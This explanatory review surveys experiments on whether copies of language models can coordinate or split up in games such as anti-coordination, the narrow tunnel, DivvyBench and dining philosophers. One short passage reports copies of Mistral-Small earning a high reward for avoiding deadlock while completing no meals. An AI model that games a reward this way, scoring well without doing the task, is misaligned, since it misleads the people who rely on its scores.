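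Each instance saw the payoff table and returned a probability for every action. Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the pair's expected joint payoff from these probabilities, so a model could randomize evenly between two actions just by writing "50% each". They also rotated the actions' names so that a bias toward the first option listed wouldn't be mistaken for coordination. They ran about 53,000 games, including the team games described below.

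They converted each joint payoff a into a score s:

s = (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and s = (a − N)/(N − W) if a is lower.

O and W are the best and worst joint payoffs in the table, and N is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium. A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 matches that equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible. In battle of the sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2, the equilibrium gives each player 1.2, so N is 2.4. A couple who go to the same event jointly get 5 and score 1, while a couple who go to different events get 0 and score −1.

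Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games but above 0 in matching and public goods games. In the simplest two-action version of anti-coordination, a score of −0.5 means the copies choose the same action three-quarters of the time. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these results to the models' similarity.

Some open models also did badly in battle of the sexes, with Gemma 4 e4B scoring −0.88. Sinishaw and colleagues give the same explanation, but it fits this game less well. Both players know the two events by the same names, so two copies that follow the rule "choose A" meet every time, even with nothing to tell them apart. A score near −1 means that the copies almost always chose different events, probably because each picked its own favourite.

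### The highest score two copies can reach

Copies with the same input can score 1 in most of these games by both choosing the right action. In anti-coordination games with two actions and equal payoffs, their best option is for each to toss a fair coin. This is also the symmetric equilibrium, so their highest score is 0.

With k actions, the limit depends on whether the randomness is in the probabilities each copy returns or in how its answer varies between trials. If each copy returns equal probabilities for all the actions, the score is again 0. But the published scores are averages over separate trials, and a copy could return a single action that varies at random between trials. The pair then scores 1 when the actions differ and −1 when they are the same. Two such copies choose the same action with probability at least 1/k, so their average score is at most 1 − 2/k. This limit is 0 with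 two actions, 0.33 with three and 0.8 with ten, and it averages 0.57 over all the sizes from two to ten.

| Game | Highest score for copies with the same input | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| matching | 1 | 0.86 to 1.00 | best ones close to the commercial models |
| stag hunt | 1 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B |
| public goods | 1 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B |
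| prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0.47 to 0.60 | mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| battle of the sexes | 1, using the events' names | 0.47 to 0.60 | some far below 0 |
| chicken | 1 if both swerving is a best outcome | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
| anti-coordination | 0 with two actions, 0.57 on average at most | 0.86 to 1.00 | several below −0.5 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini both scored above the limit in anti-coordination. With three actions, Gemini averaged 0.99 over the seven kinds of game. Since the maximum score in each is 1, it must have scored about 0.9 or more in anti-coordination. The experiment's payoffs were less regular than those in this calculation, so the exact limits will differ. But the limit can't be close to 1 under any payoffs, because a score near 1 requires the players to choose different actions almost every time.

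Something must therefore have distinguished the two instances, most likely a player number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the instances "as Players 1 and 2", but in their discussion they say that the agents had no player index to break the tie. They don't print the prompts, and they plan to release the code once the paper is accepted. If the prompts contained the numbers, the instances could solve every anti-coordination game with the rule "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 takes the second". The payoff table could also have served as a label if one instance was choosing a row and the other a column.

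If so, the small models had a label and failed to use it. The results would then show that two commercial models can settle on the same rule for using a label, but not that copies with identical prompts can split up reliably.

Size mattered little among the open models. Gemma 3 12B didn't consistently beat Gemma 3 1B. The 12B model got the highest score of any open model in chicken, 0.76, but was one of the worst in anti-coordination. One would expect these results from copies that act alike and, in chicken, both swerve.

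Ballestero and colleagues provide better evidence that similarity itself makes it hard to differ. They had players name a city or a colour. Pairs of different models gave the same answer less often than pairs of copies did, whatever the incentive. Giving the instances different personas also made matching answers less common. Models that matched more often when any answer would do also matched more often when rewarded for differing.

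The models often understood the task, since they wrote that they should choose something obscure. They did better when the instructions told them to list many valid answers and then pick one at random. A higher temperature also helped them differ, but it made them worse at matching. Even at extreme temperatures, they were still worse than people at differing.

### Teams of copies

In the team games, Sinishaw and colleagues had two teams of two or three instances play each other. The payoffs depended only on how many members of each team chose each action, so teammates were interchangeable. They used only the open models because of the cost of running every player separately.

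With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best, both scoring about 0.5 in congestion games, where the payoff falls as more agents use the same resource. All eleven models scored above 0 in threshold games, which reward both teams if each reaches its own target number. But most scored below 0 in congestion games, and none scored above 0 in "best shot" games. In those games, the highest effort can help everyone, but effort lowers the payoff of the agent making it, so ideally only one agent would volunteer.

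With three actions, nearly all the scores fell below 0. The same two models still did clearly better than the equilibrium in threshold games, scoring 0.24 and 0.21, but not in any other kind of game. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the models have too many possibilities to consider. Three teammates can split between two actions in 4 ways, compared with 10 ways among three actions.

Even with perfect reasoning, three copies succeed at most 44% of the time when exactly one of them must act. This limit helps explain why the scores are far below 1, but not why they are below 0, since every agent could have returned the equilibrium probabilities.

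### Giving way in a narrow tunnel

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used nine small cooperative games to find out where coordination breaks down. They tested text agents, which read the rules and their own role and then chose each action, and code agents, which wrote a program with instructions for both players. The researchers could then pair one player's half of a program with the other player's half from the same program, from a program the same model had written separately, or from another model's program.

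One game, the narrow tunnel, is based on a video of two Waymo cars that each tried to let the other through. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and must swap places. The middle tile has room for only one agent, and if both try to enter it, neither moves. On every turn, each agent moves left, moves right or stays, and the pair loses a point per turn until both have arrived. The fastest solution, in which one agent waits beside the middle tile while the other passes, scores −5.

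One agent starts on the left and the other on the right, so they already have labels and only need a rule for who goes first. Text agents playing with copies of themselves managed this well. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −5.58 and GPT-5.2 averaged −8.92, and only one of their 100 games ended at −20 or worse, which counted as a failure. Code agents had more trouble:

| Model that wrote the program | With its own other half | With the same model's other programs | With other models' programs |
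|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5.00 | −5.00 | −17.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.17 | −5.17 | −17.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.33 | −5.67 | −13.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −5.00 | −68.33 | −34.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −36.83 | −36.83 | −26.94 |

Claude's programs worked perfectly with their own other halves, but when the researchers paired six that it had written separately, two of the three pairs failed. In one program, Claude made the agent heading right wait and called this a natural convention, but GPT-5.2 wrote a program in which that agent goes first. If these two programs meet, either both agents wait or both keep trying to enter the middle tile, depending on which starts where. A coin toss after a few wasted turns would get them unstuck.

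Instances of one model don't always choose the same rule, even though this is a matching problem that copies should be able to solve. In Claude's failures, the instances chose different rules despite a warning in the prompt about incompatible conventions.

Another of the nine games shows how a rule meant to separate two players can fail. In each of ten rounds, two players choose one of five levers and score a point if they choose the same one. Each player has a private, random numbering of the levers and sees the other's choices in their own numbering. Players who only tried levers that neither had used would average 8.7 points. Text agents averaged 6.1 with Grok 4.1 Fast and 7.2 with GPT-5.2.

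In one program for this game, Claude reasoned correctly that after a miss one player should move to the other's lever and the other should stay. Its rule was to move if the other's lever had a higher number than one's own, and otherwise to stay. But it had both players start with the lever numbered 1 in their own private numbering. After a miss, each sees a higher number and moves, so they swap levers. Each then sees a lower number and stays for the rest of the game. They score only if their first choices match, so they average 2 points. If they had started with random levers, the private numberings would have worked like independent coin flips.

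Claude's programs for this game averaged 2.27 when paired with their own other halves but 9.18 when paired with its separately written programs. A pair in which one player always stays and the other moves would average 9.2, so the separately written programs probably differed in this way. Writing different rules helped in this game but left the agents stuck in the tunnel.

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

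Knowing that the partner is a copy should help most in games where copies do best by acting alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling nine models how similar their partner's decision-making was, from 0% to 100%. In the prisoner's dilemma, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but less often at higher levels.

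Kundu and colleagues also prove that exact copies should play the best symmetric profile if each assumes that the other will match any change it makes to its strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma this means cooperating, but in the taxi game it still means tossing a fair coin, so knowing about their similarity doesn't let the copies exceed the usual limit.

Models sometimes cooperate even when the similarity is meaningless. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the score supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, telling models that they faced an identical copy changed what they wrote about the partner but had little effect on how often they agreed.

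Hayler and colleagues found that the same information could do harm. They used the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice either signals to Bob with a light or shows Bob the pet. In their version, showing the pet deducts 5 points, and Bob can take a safe half point instead of guessing. Strangers do best if Alice shows the pet, which earns 5 points in total. Two copies could earn 10 by using the light, if both read it the same way.

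After the researchers added to the prompt that the partner was "an identical instance of yourself", GPT-5.2 showed the pet about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it switched on the light, whether the pet was a cat or a dog, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, went from showing a dog more than 95% of the time to showing it around 50% of the time. As Bob, they also guessed more often instead of taking the safe half point. The models acted as if they shared a convention with their copies, but they had no consistent convention.

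One reason may be that the instances had different inputs. One prompt asked for Alice's move and the other for Bob's, so each instance had to work out what the light meant from the position of its own role. To benefit from being copies, both would first have to work out the same rule covering both roles, and then each carry out its part. Gemini 3 Pro came close to this without any hint about its partner. It consistently used "light on" to mean "cat", so it succeeded when paired with itself but not with other models.

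Rules based on words can also give different results depending on the wording of the game. Many code agents relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

More reasoning didn't reliably help. As Alice, Claude Opus 5 never showed the pet with low reasoning effort and showed it 74% of the time with high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%. The smaller GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 as effort increased, because it more often relied on a shared convention that didn't exist.

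### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and add it to their agents' prompts. It serves the same purpose as the shared training method in Other-Play, since it doesn't mention any particular game.

Their hand-written definition tells agents to avoid arbitrary conventions and gives two tests for recognizing them: whether a different but equivalent signalling convention would work just as well, and, for players in symmetric positions, whether the roles could be swapped. The table shows how this definition affects text agents paired with copies of themselves.

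| Game | Model | Average score without | Average score with | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| cat and dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| ten rounds of a similar game | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| ten rounds of a similar game | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| narrow tunnel | Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.58 | −5.94 | 0% | 0% |
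| narrow tunnel | GPT-5.2 | −8.92 | −8.38 | 2% | 2% |
| brittle bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |
| brittle bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10% | 10% |

The definition worked well in the single-round cat-and-dog game. Both models always showed the pet, and four models also did so in every pairing with one another. The definition reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2.

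The definition also made the agents too cautious. In the ten-round game, players can learn what each signal means in the early rounds and then earn 10 points a round. With the definition, both models instead revealed the answer in every round and earned 5 points each time. They avoided all failures but gave up 40% to 48% of their points.

In the brittle bridge game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row. The penalty for a collapse is 1,000 points. The definition greatly improved Grok's average score, but failures doubled because the agents now waited for each other to go first.

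The test about swapping roles probably contributes to this. "The agent on the left goes first" fails the test because "the agent on the right goes first" would work equally well. Under the definition, the agents are also supposed to judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential, but that doesn't settle the matter, because they need some such rule unless they toss a coin, even though the choice between the two rules is arbitrary.

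Code agents benefited less. In the narrow tunnel, the failure rate fell from 17% to 11% when the programs came from different models, but stayed at 20% when the same model wrote each program separately.

The researchers also had a language model search for a better definition by repeatedly revising candidates and keeping those that scored well. The search produced a one-sentence definition, under which agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. As a text agent, Grok did better with this definition than with the hand-written one.

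Hayler and colleagues think it is better to be too cautious than to rely on conventions that clash, and they leave open how to avoid both. Yuan and colleagues tried a coordination-friendly definition on longer tasks and found that it failed wherever its fixed rule didn't suit the target.

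## Language-model copies dividing work over many steps

Copies that collide in one step can try again in the next, so splitting up should be easier over many steps than in a single round. Yuan and colleagues tested this with DivvyBench, in which two copies of one model have ten steps to take eight targets. On every step, both choose a target at the same moment, without exchanging messages. They see the same list of remaining targets and, afterwards, each other's choices. The targets are balls on a table, areas for drones to survey or places in a home to search. There are three tasks:

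- In the splitting task, an agent takes a target only if the other agent chooses a different one.
- In the meeting task, the agents take a target only if both choose it on the same step.
- The mixed task has four targets of each kind.

A pair succeeds only if it takes all eight targets in time. The fewest possible steps are four, eight and six. One agent could finish the splitting task alone in eight steps, so a pair would also succeed if the other agent only waited.

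### Why a role name isn't enough

At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, pairs with identical prompts never finished the ball-splitting task. Both agents reached for the same ball, saw the collision, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Yuan and colleagues then named one agent Leader and the other Follower, but the pairs still never finished. The names distinguished the agents, but the agents had no rule linking names to balls, such as "the Leader takes the first ball on the list and the Follower takes the second".

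A higher temperature separated the agents on some steps but also made them less reliable in the meeting task. At 0.7, the temperature used in the main experiments, agents with role names and an ordinary reasoning prompt finished the splitting task 41% of the time and the meeting task 97% of the time.

The splitting task is easy for agents that can randomize evenly. They need four successful steps and can collide up to six times and still finish, so two copies choosing at random among the remaining targets would finish in time in about 98% of attempts. (In the meeting task, they would finish in about one in 1,800 attempts.) The models did much worse than random choice in the splitting task, probably because they kept favouring the same few targets even at higher temperatures.

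### Predicting a copy of oneself

Another approach is to have each agent predict the other's next choice and respond to it, which researchers call theory of mind. Suppose one agent expects the other to take the red ball, so it reaches for the blue one. The other agent reasons the same way and also reaches for blue, so both predictions are wrong and the agents collide. In the meeting task, the same reasoning makes both predictions correct, because each agent expects the other to choose red and reaches for red too.

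Yuan and colleagues found that, with their basic version of this method, agents predicted the other's choice correctly on over 90% of steps in the meeting task but only about 30% in the splitting task. Seeing the other agent's past choices didn't help. In the splitting task, accuracy was 34% on the first step and 31% after that.

Even so, prediction raised success in the splitting task from 41% to 73%. A wrong prediction does no harm if it still leads the two agents to different targets, and their predictions sometimes differed by chance. These chance differences also lowered success in the meeting task from 97% to 87%, because when several targets looked equally likely, the agents could guess differently and miss each other.

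### Theory of Scene

Yuan and colleagues propose a prompt called Theory of Scene, which has each agent fill in five fields before it acts. The example below is for the Follower in the mixed task, after the four balls that need both agents are gone.

| Field | What the agent writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| state | what it sees and which actions are possible | orange, purple, pink and brown are left |
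| role | whether the agents share the same targets or already have separate parts of the work | they share the targets |
| task | whether each target needs all the agents, only one agent or a series of stages | each ball needs exactly one agent |
| plan | the rule for that kind of target, applied in a fixed order | the Leader takes orange and the Follower takes purple |
| action | one of the permitted actions | pick purple |

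The prompt includes a rule for each kind of target. If a target needs all the agents, they all go to the first such target in the order. If it needs only one, they divide the targets by role. If the work has stages, each agent does the stage that belongs to its role. If the agents' roles already give them separate work, each does its own part.

Yuan and colleagues describe this as deriving a division of labour from the scene. In DivvyBench, however, the prompt contains the rules for meeting and for dividing, and the task description specifies how many agents each target needs. The model only has to match the right rule to each target and apply it in the same order as its copy. This makes Theory of Scene more like a written convention that covers several situations than a way for agents to invent one.

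The table shows success rates at temperature 0.7. Every method received the same role names and observations.

| Method | Splitting | Meeting | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary reasoning (ReAct) | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| choose what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| coordination-friendly definition | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| basic prediction | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
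| inferring the other's intentions (ProAgent) | 68.7% | 72.0% | 34.7% | 58.4% |
| testing hypotheses about the other (HypMinds) | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% | 58.4% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

A rule without role names, which Yuan and colleagues didn't test, could come close to these scores if a program drew the random numbers. Both agents would take the targets that need two agents in list order, then choose evenly at random among the rest. They would finish the meeting task every time, the splitting task about 98% of the time and the mixed task about 95%. Roles would matter more if the agents had fewer steps to spare for collisions. Agents using Theory of Scene also divided targets imperfectly, taking nothing on about 15% of their steps in the splitting task.

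### What the role name and the instructions each contribute

Neither the role names nor the instructions were enough for the splitting task. These are the success rates at temperature 0:

| | No role names | Leader and Follower |
|---|---|---|
| without Theory of Scene (balls only) | 0% | 0% |
| with Theory of Scene | 0.7% | 100% |

In the meeting task, Theory of Scene succeeded every time even without role names, because the agents only had to choose the first target on the list. In the splitting task, a higher temperature was a poor substitute for role names, raising success to at most 13%.

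The wording of the names had a smaller effect. With "A0" and "A1" instead of "Leader" and "Follower", the pairs finished the splitting task 93% of the time at temperature 0 and 99% at 0.7. Both sets of names distinguish the agents equally well, but "Leader" and "Follower" may indicate more clearly which agent goes first.

To find out which instructions mattered, Yuan and colleagues removed one field at a time while keeping the role names.

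| Version | Splitting | Meeting | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| all fields | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| without the role field | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| without the task field | 83.3% | 76.0% | 18.0% |

In DivvyBench, the gain comes mainly from combining the role names with the task field, which contains the instruction to divide targets in a fixed order. The role field adds almost nothing because the two agents always share the targets.

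Adding the task field to the basic prediction method raised success in the splitting task from 73% to 91% but lowered it in the meeting task from 87% to 69%. The agents now had the rule for meeting at the first target, but they still acted on their predictions.

The role field was more useful in two other tests. In GovSim, five agents harvest a shared resource that doubles after each round, up to a limit of 100 units, and collapses if it falls below 5. With Theory of Scene, the resource lasted for 85% of the game on average, compared with 58% without the role field and 68% without the task field. The best competing approach, the coordination-friendly definition, reached 59%. In Overcooked, where two agents share a kitchen, Theory of Scene delivered 3.67 dishes per game, compared with 3.13 for the best competing approach.

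GovSim mostly rewards agents for acting alike, since five agents can each take ten units a round indefinitely. With 100 agents, however, they must take different roles, because the resource can sustain a harvest of only 50 units and agents can take only whole units. Half of them must take one unit and the other half none.

### Larger teams, other models and different lists

Theory of Scene stayed nearly perfect in DivvyBench with teams of two to five agents. The other methods got worse in the meeting task as teams grew, because all the agents had to choose the same target. If each agent independently goes to the right target 90% of the time, two agents meet there 81% of the time and five agents only 59%.

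The results also held for other models. Theory of Scene averaged 100% with copies of Gemma-4-26B, 99.8% with GPT-OSS-20B and 98% with Qwen3.5-9B. The ranking of the other methods changed from model to model.

Yuan and colleagues also paired their main model, Qwen3.5-35B, with Gemma and with the smaller Qwen. Theory of Scene averaged 100% with Gemma and 98.2% with the smaller Qwen, so the agents didn't have to be copies to follow the same written rule. Basic prediction averaged 83.8% with Gemma as the partner, compared with 71.1% for two copies of the main model and 78.0% for two copies of Gemma, so the difference between the models seems to have helped. The coordination-friendly definition averaged 53.3% with two copies of the main model and 82.2% when Gemma replaced one of them. But two copies of Gemma also averaged 82.2%, so that gain may be due as much to Gemma's ability as to the difference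 between the models.

An accidental difference between agents can help in one task and hurt in another. In the main experiments, both agents saw the targets in the same order. The table shows the results when Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one agent.

| Method | Splitting, same list | Splitting, reversed list | Meeting, same list | Meeting, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary reasoning | 41% | 95% | 97% | 0% |
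| Theory of Scene | 99% | 99% | 100% | 93% |

With ordinary reasoning, each agent tended to start from the top of its own list, so agents with lists in opposite orders went to different targets whether or not they needed to meet. With Theory of Scene, their reasoning allowed for the possibility that their lists might differ, and they often sorted the targets by name instead, which gave them a shared order.

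### Philosophers who need two forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested copies on a classic computer science problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

When all five acted at once, games with copies of GPT-5.2 ended in deadlock 25% of the time. The rate was 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, 70% for Grok 4.1, 77% for Llama 4 Maverick and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Philosophers that chose actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of games. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried different changes with Gemini, running 20 to 30 games for each:

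| Change | Games that ended in deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 0.15 |
| one round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 0.56 |
| instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| instruction to wait a random number of turns | 0% | 0.28 |
| even-numbered philosophers start with the right fork, odd-numbered ones with the left | 0% | 0.73 |

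Both randomness and a rule based on numbers prevented deadlock, but the philosophers ate far more often with the rule. Thinking about the others also worked well here, perhaps because one philosopher acting differently is enough to prevent deadlock. The models chose their words with some randomness, so in later rounds of messages they could build on any difference in the first round.

Taking turns to act also prevented deadlock for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama. Claude still failed in 60% of games, mostly because its copies waited too often and ran out of time.

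Agents can avoid collisions without getting any work done. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Hasan and BusiReddyGari scored games with a reward that included a bonus for avoiding deadlock. Copies of Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 without eating any meals.

### Colouring a ring with two colours

In *LoopBench* (2025), Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues arranged copies of a model in rings of 3, 5 or 11. On each step, every copy chose one of two colours and tried to differ from its two neighbours. The colours can't alternate perfectly around a ring with an odd number of copies, so at least one pair of neighbours always matches. If all the copies start red and each switches in response, they all turn blue, then red again.

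Each copy saw its own history and its neighbours' colours, and could write private notes for its next turn. Parsaee and colleagues ran each setting five times, with 15 steps per run. A score of 100 means the ring had the fewest possible neighbours with matching colours throughout, and 0 means no improvement on the start.

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, a reasoning model | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
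| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| program that updates its colour with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| random choice | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |

The small model, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini all stayed stuck. OpenAI's o3 escaped, but in the smaller rings it scored only slightly higher than random choice. This isn't surprising for the ring of three, where every arrangement is optimal unless all three colours are the same, so random choice produces an optimal arrangement three-quarters of the time. The main advantage of o3 was that it almost never left a good arrangement once it had found one.

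The notes suggest how o3 escaped. In early notes, copies recommended choosing a colour their neighbours weren't using. After several rounds of switching back and forth, some copies wrote that they should wait a turn before changing. In one ring of five, three copies kept their colours while the other two continued switching, and the ring reached its best arrangement on the next step.

Waiting helps only if some copies wait while others don't. The copies ran at temperature 1, so their notes could differ by chance, but each also knew its own and its neighbours' numbers in the ring. LoopBench therefore can't show whether o3 would have escaped without these numbers. In a few other runs, GPT-5.1 explicitly used the numbers, with the rule that the copy with the lowest number switches and the others stay.

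Parsaee and colleagues also gave the final notes from a successful o3 run to copies of o3-mini, which then escaped in two of three attempts. Three attempts are very few, but the result fits Theory of Scene, where models could follow a written rule they didn't come up with themselves.

### Whether groups develop roles unaided

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game in which agents do better if they settle into different habits. Ten copies each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The copies don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

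Suppose ten copies' guesses must add up to 84. If all ten guess 8, the total is 80, and if all guess 9, it is 90. Copies that always guess alike can reach only multiples of ten, so they would swing between too low and too high. They would win if six guessed 8 and four guessed 9. If each copy independently guessed 9 with probability 0.4 and 8 otherwise, this split would occur in about one round in four.

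Riedl compared three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended narrowing the range by guessing its midpoint. The second also gave each copy a different persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess. Riedl looked for distinct roles by testing whether agents in a group made consistently different guesses or adjusted their guesses at different rates.

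With GPT-4.1, more groups had distinct agents when they had personas, and still more when they also thought about the others. But success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts over 200 groups each. The results for other models were:

| Model | Success: plain | Success: personas | Success: personas and thinking about others | Distinct agents: plain | Distinct agents: personas | Distinct agents: personas and thinking about others |
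|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

Most of the smallest model's groups had distinct agents, but few groups won. Random variation can make agents differ without making their guesses add up to the target.

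Which personas a group had made no detectable difference, so the personas may have served mainly as labels. All the agents told to think about the others also had personas, so the experiment can't show whether that instruction would help copies with identical prompts. Riedl also used only one task, and the evidence that complementary guesses caused more wins was weak.

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) looked for roles in conversation. Groups of models with no assigned roles discussed a fictional project, such as a food delivery app. Some groups had seven different models, and others had eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Two other models coded each message for five behaviours, such as assigning a task, agreeing with a named agent or commenting on the discussion.

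El Kandoussi compared how often agents in the same group showed each behaviour, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the mix of behaviours is the same. The average score was 0.85 for the copies and 0.56 for the different models. When the different models saw each other's real names instead of neutral ones like "Agent-A", their average rose to 0.77.

These figures describe conversational style, and El Kandoussi didn't measure how well the groups did the work. The comparison used copies of only one model. The mixed groups also differed from the groups of copies by including an eighth agent that always failed.

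El Kandoussi argues that the roles came from the interaction, because the same behaviours almost disappeared when each model worked alone. But an agent working alone has nobody to agree with or assign tasks to. The roles may instead have come from different habits that the models brought to the group.

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) removed the role instructions from three copies of a model that normally worked as a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The division of labour largely disappeared. The copies still had position numbers, so this is another case where labels alone didn't divide the work. However, the new prompt asked every copy for an answer, which could also explain the change.

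Without the roles, the team's first answers were no less accurate, and the team recovered from mistakes more often. In the original team, the reviewer often held back answers that would have earned useful feedback. When Yang and colleagues kept the roles but had the team submit an answer every round, one model's recovery rate on maths problems rose from 20% to 61%.

Training can produce a clearer division of labour. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven agents that learned the game Cleanup without role names. Three collected apples, three only cleaned and one barely moved. But each agent had its own adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters, so the agents were no longer copies.

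In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the instances share one model, which learns from collective rewards how to assign them to roles. During training on software tasks, the share of building roles fell by 26 percentage points, while the shares of leading and checking roles rose by 12 and 14 points. The model assigns each instance a role when it "hires" the instance, before work starts.
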